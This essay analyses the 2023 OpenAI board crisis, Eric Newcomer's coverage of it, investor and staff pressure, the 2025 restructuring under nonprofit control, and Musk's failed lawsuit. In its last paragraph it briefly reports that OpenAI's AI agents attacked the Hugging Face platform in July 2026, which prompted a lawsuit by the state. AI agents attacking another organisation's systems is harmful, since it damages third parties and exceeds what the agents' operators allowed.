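Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Fortune (2023) described those ties on 20 November in an article that compared OpenAI with FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had championed the movement, but the magazine called OpenAI's case more complicated. According to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten that *Tasha McCauley* reproduces, Open Philanthropy gained a board seat by supporting OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and the seat later went to Toner.

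According to the description of the December 2023 podcast episode *Helen versus Sam* (Sandelson, 2023), Toner called herself an effective altruist, and the movement had "fuelled" both the firing and the rehiring.

The best argument for this view is that Toner had a motive to remove Altman before he could remove her. In October 2023, she co-wrote a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's, and Altman was furious. Toner says he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when the board was already talking seriously about firing him. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives also discussed the paper in a chat channel that Sutskever could read, and wrote that the company needed to shed its association with effective altruism.

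Altman's objection to the paper was not unreasonable, though he made it angrily. Sutskever thought that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he testified that he had at one point told Altman he supported removing Toner. Within weeks he joined her in removing Altman. His own low opinion of Altman, which he had held for at least a year, explains this change of sides more easily than loyalty to Toner or her movement.

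Two episodes after the firing also seem to fit the ideological account. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He also testified that Anthropic had proposed a merger that weekend in which it would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has since disputed his account, saying she did not set up the call and that the other directors did not support a merger.

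OpenAI's lawyer brought out both episodes in the deposition, along with Toner's links through Open Philanthropy to Anthropic's founders. OpenAI benefited from presenting the firing as the work of a faction, though that doesn't make the episodes untrue. Even if Sutskever remembers them accurately, they show how far Toner would put the mission ahead of the company once the crisis had begun, not why she voted to fire Altman.

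The simplest objection to the coup theory is that Toner and McCauley needed the votes of both D'Angelo and Sutskever, and D'Angelo had never publicly identified with effective altruism. The accusations also came largely from Murati, whose complaints were about management. Effective altruism may well have made Toner and McCauley take dishonesty more seriously than an ordinary board would have, but it does much less to explain the other two votes. Sutskever testified that he had thought Altman was lying, and by Toner's account D'Angelo had stopped believing Altman too.

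Eric Newcomer left all of this out of his November posts, and there is no known Newcomer article on the subject since. The closest is a later podcast in which Newcomer and Renbarger discussed power struggles and departures at OpenAI. In his weekend column, he asked readers to give the directors time, and they would have judged that request better if they had known what two of the directors believed about AI. He also cited Anthropic's founding as a warning about Altman without mentioning that one of the directors had just praised Anthropic in a paper, though he may not have known about it. But he avoided the explanation that has held up worst by keeping to what his sources had told him about trust.

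### Newcomer's four claims

The evidence supports the column's main claim that some directors distrusted Altman. Eric Newcomer may have been too cautious in writing "some", since Toner spoke for all four. Whether Altman deserved their distrust is still disputed.

The evidence also supports his opinion that the board had no "single skeleton" in mind. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", and Sutskever said he had tried to paint a picture from many small pieces of evidence. The dispute over Toner's paper may have affected the timing, but she said the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman.

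Accounts differ on whether Altman's removal was long in preparation. Eric Newcomer sensed that the decision had been "stewing for a while", and for Sutskever that was true. He told the lawyers that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which became possible after a run of departures that Newcomer's column had also noted. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition, however, he said that "planning" was the wrong word because removing Altman had not been feasible, and that he collected the screenshots when the other directors asked for them. He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Sutskever had therefore wanted Altman out for a long time, but the board as a whole prepared badly and in a hurry.

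The role of existential risk is unresolved. The Newcomer column treated it as an aggravating factor, because Sutskever seemed genuinely worried about a super-powerful AI and such a danger would make any loss of trust more serious. McCauley's and Sutskever's testimony shows that at least two directors saw such a connection. Neither said they would have kept Altman if OpenAI had been making something less dangerous.

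## The case for giving the board time, and what became of nonprofit control

Eric Newcomer built the weekend column's case for patience on Altman's own praise of the board. Newcomer made the argument loosely, over several paragraphs, but its steps are these:

1. Altman had used nonprofit control to win trust for OpenAI. He told Congress, "We are governed by a nonprofit," and said that its mission and charter drove the company's activities.
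2. Such a board is only worth having if it can act in ways that frustrate investors.
3. This board had lost trust in Altman.
4. Outsiders did not know enough to judge the decision, and if OpenAI might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the choice of who leads it deserved more than a weekend's thought.
5. So nobody should press the directors to reverse themselves before they and Altman's other critics had had time to explain.

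The first two steps are convincing. Altman could hardly present the board to Congress as a safeguard and then complain when it acted as one. But these steps show only that the directors had the right to dismiss him, not that they used it well.

The column's ending also went further than its argument allowed. Eric Newcomer wanted the directors to have time to describe a future for OpenAI "without putting Altman back in charge", but if he didn't know enough to judge the firing, he couldn't rule out Altman's return either.

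Newcomer wrote that the directors had "bungled the public communication so far", had offered no particularly specific grievances and needed to explain themselves better. But he argued that their poor explanation didn't prove they had no good reason.

### Replies to the column

The directors never gave a better explanation while it could still have helped them. They published no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty before they gave way on Tuesday, and Toner's first long interview came six months later. Platformer concluded that "in the end their silence doomed them". This seriously weakens the column's plea for time, which depended on the board using that time to explain itself.

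Newcomer's readers could suspend judgment for a month without losing anything, but OpenAI's employees risked losing their colleagues and much of the value of their shares if they waited.

Still, the directors got a better settlement by holding out. Platformer reported that Altman's side had at first wanted him reinstated and every director gone. After the directors refused for a few days, D'Angelo kept his seat, the departing directors got a say in choosing new ones, and Altman's side accepted an independent investigation. That partly supports Newcomer's advice not to give in quickly, although the delay did not produce a public explanation.

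Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, criticized OpenAI's nonprofit structure. In *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, published after Microsoft's announcement, he endorsed Newcomer's "thoughtful column" and agreed that the board was doing its job, since its duty was to the mission and not to profit. But he thought the crisis had discredited the idea that a company could sensibly be anything other than a for-profit corporation.

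Thompson reasoned that advanced AI needs enormous computing power. OpenAI had barred itself from an ordinary venture capital deal, so it gave Microsoft rights to its technology in exchange for computing credits. As a result, the directors could fire Altman but could not stop Microsoft from hiring him and his staff to continue the same work. In effect, a charity committed to safe AI had handed that work to one of the world's largest companies.

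Thompson was right that the directors had little leverage, but this had as much to do with OpenAI's dependence on a single supplier as with its being a nonprofit. A for-profit startup that had made the same deal with Microsoft would have been almost as exposed. An ordinary for-profit board has no duty to put a public mission ahead of its shareholders, so Thompson's remedy gives up what Newcomer wanted to protect.

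### How investors and staff put pressure on the board

OpenAI's investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that their share of the profits gave them no influence and that the firing surprised them. CNBC's *Sam Altman's back* reported that Microsoft, Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global pushed for his return, though none of them had a board seat. Sources told Fortune that some venture investors had also not ruled out suing.

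Microsoft had the most leverage, since it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had yet to pay out much of its promised $13 billion. Thompson noted that Microsoft also held a perpetual licence to all of OpenAI's technology except AGI, including the source code and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, OpenAI's researchers could therefore expect to keep working with much the same models. The offer made their threat to leave far more believable.

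But Microsoft had good reasons to want OpenAI intact. It used OpenAI's models in its own software and sold access to them through its cloud service. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft might still owe OpenAI billions even as part of its investment went to waste.

Employees had money at stake as well. Thrive was preparing a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier in the year. In a tender offer, outside investors buy shares from employees and other existing holders, so employees with shares could have sold them at a large profit. If most of the staff left, the sale would probably collapse.

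Early investors also had large gains on paper. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* estimated that Khosla Ventures' $50 million investment, made at a $1 billion valuation, would be worth $4.3 billion at the tender price. Sacra multiplied the investment by 86 without accounting for dilution from later share issues, so the real gain was probably smaller.

About 97% of employees eventually signed the letter threatening to leave. Their signatures don't show how much they were motivated by loyalty and how much by money. Carter (2023) reported in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* that some signatories could lose their right to work in the country if they quit, which suggests that the tender offer was not their only motive.

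The directors had expected pressure from investors and the press. Two people familiar with their thinking told Time magazine that the board had misjudged the reaction inside the company, partly because senior executives had come to directors with complaints about Altman.

Eric Newcomer reported little of this himself. In the weekend column he only passed on reports that Microsoft was working with Tiger Global and Thrive to reinstate Altman. He also cited a "potential $86 billion valuation" as one of Altman's achievements, without telling readers that this was the price in a share sale led by Thrive, in which employees hoped to sell. Readers who knew that would have been more cautious about the heart emojis employees were posting in Altman's support.

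The column named Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky and investor Ron Conway as public supporters of Altman. Altman later credited them with helping to save the company and stopping him from "making several mistakes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*). There is no known Newcomer post about the investors' campaign from the weeks after Altman's return.

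### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors got little formal power from the settlement. Nadella had said that OpenAI's governance needed to change, but the new board planned no seats for Microsoft, Khosla, Sequoia or Thrive, as Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*. Microsoft received only a non-voting observer. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024 as new directors joined, according to The AI Economy's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024).

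On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The new corporation would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

A week later, Newcomer's *A Key Fight for 2025* (Renbarger and Weber, 2025) called the plan "hardly unexpected" but predicted that the change would be far from routine. It noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had just backed Musk's lawsuit through the advocacy group Encode, which contended that the plan defrauded the charity's donors.

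OpenAI abandoned the plan on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Two days later, Dotan wrote in Newcomer that this was "a retreat from what the company publicly proposed in December". He added that OpenAI had told some investors privately about the conversion before announcing it. OpenAI still planned to create a public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' returns.

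The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, probably did the most to force the reversal. California's Rob Bonta had investigated the original and revised plans for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware's Kathy Jennings announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that her office would not object to the revised plan.

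### What the nonprofit has now

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

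Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, now including AGI, but lost its exclusive cloud rights, Fortune (2025) reported.

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote as OpenAI's chair that the nonprofit "remains in control". OpenAI had agreed on the terms of that control with California a day earlier, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

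- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or any material cut in its own rights.

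Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics, compares this outcome with the old structure and the abandoned plan:

| | Old structure, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Control over management | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
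| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | For safety and security decisions only |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond its powers over safety and directors |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus the warrant |

The critics called the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure. They worried most that nearly the same people sit on both boards and so owe loyalty to both the charity and the company's shareholders.

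Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Assuming one vote per share and the stakes held in October 2025, they could override the Foundation only if Microsoft and more than five-sixths of the other holders agreed.

The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's has barely shrunk, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors serve on both. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. That met a condition of the agreement about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year.

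It is harder to say whether the charity got a fair price. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the charity had owned most of OpenAI's future profits and gave up more than $250 billion in value. His estimate depends on OpenAI earning far more than the caps allowed investors to keep, and OpenAI has not published the details of those caps.

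A tax filing valued the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

### The verdict in Musk's suit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found unanimously, after less than two hours, that he had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) explains that Musk had three years to sue. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, but he did not sue until 2024.

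The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported her saying there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

Because the claims were late, the jury did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports. The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's plans but did not settle whether the company had been faithful to its charity. In June, OpenAI said it had filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

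### The crisis or the need for capital?

The changes that followed directly from the crisis were the early ones: the new directors, Microsoft's observer and the WilmerHale review. OpenAI later removed the profit caps, mainly because it needed money. Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the new structure would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. A further $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank had depended on the conversion, according to the podcast Keen On America.

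In a letter to Bonta of 15 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued through its lawyers that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because of its unusual governance. OpenAI had an incentive to say this, since Bonta could oppose the change. Bloomberg had also reported that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but the two claims could both be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs even if some investors decline.

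OpenAI's need for capital and the November 2023 crisis probably both contributed to the attempt to end nonprofit control. OpenAI had needed outside capital since 2019, and investors would likely have asked for ordinary shares sooner or later. But until November 2023, the risk of the board dismissing the chief executive without warning had been theoretical. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* reports that investors began demanding an end to the quasi-nonprofit structure after the firing. The timing suggests that the crisis made their demands more urgent, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would otherwise have kept the structure.

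### Testing the column's forecast

Eric Newcomer had warned that the directors' poor strategy could backfire. He wrote that Altman might start a new company with Brockman and other employees, leaving the board with "a decimated nonprofit". Altman could then end up with "more unilateral authority over the future of AI", and the episode could be "a major setback for unique structures to control AI companies".

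That nearly happened within a day or so, with Microsoft in place of a new company. Altman instead returned to OpenAI on worse terms than before, without a board seat and facing an investigation. His position then improved, and by March 2024 he was back on the board and three of the four directors who had fired him were gone. "Unilateral" would still be too strong, because most of the company's directors must be independent and the Foundation can replace them.

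The company's directors might now find it harder to act on a dispute like the one in 2023, which WilmerHale found was not about product safety. If a similar quarrel about candor didn't count as a safety matter, they could no longer consider the mission alone and would have to balance it against shareholders' interests.

Newcomer was partly right about unusual structures. OpenAI's charity lost its control over management, its authority over AGI and its claim to all profits above the caps. After the firing, a Scientific American opinion piece, *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, said that any fantasies about the nonprofit structure "have been eviscerated". That goes too far, since the Foundation can now block a model's release. The crisis also did not end the idea of giving an AI company a public purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes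 Anthropic's charter, which commits the company to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The column did not anticipate the role state officials would play. OpenAI's own leaders proposed to end nonprofit control, and two attorneys general made them keep some of it. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July. But his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could use against any business, so the suit may not test whether the Foundation has used its safety powers properly.
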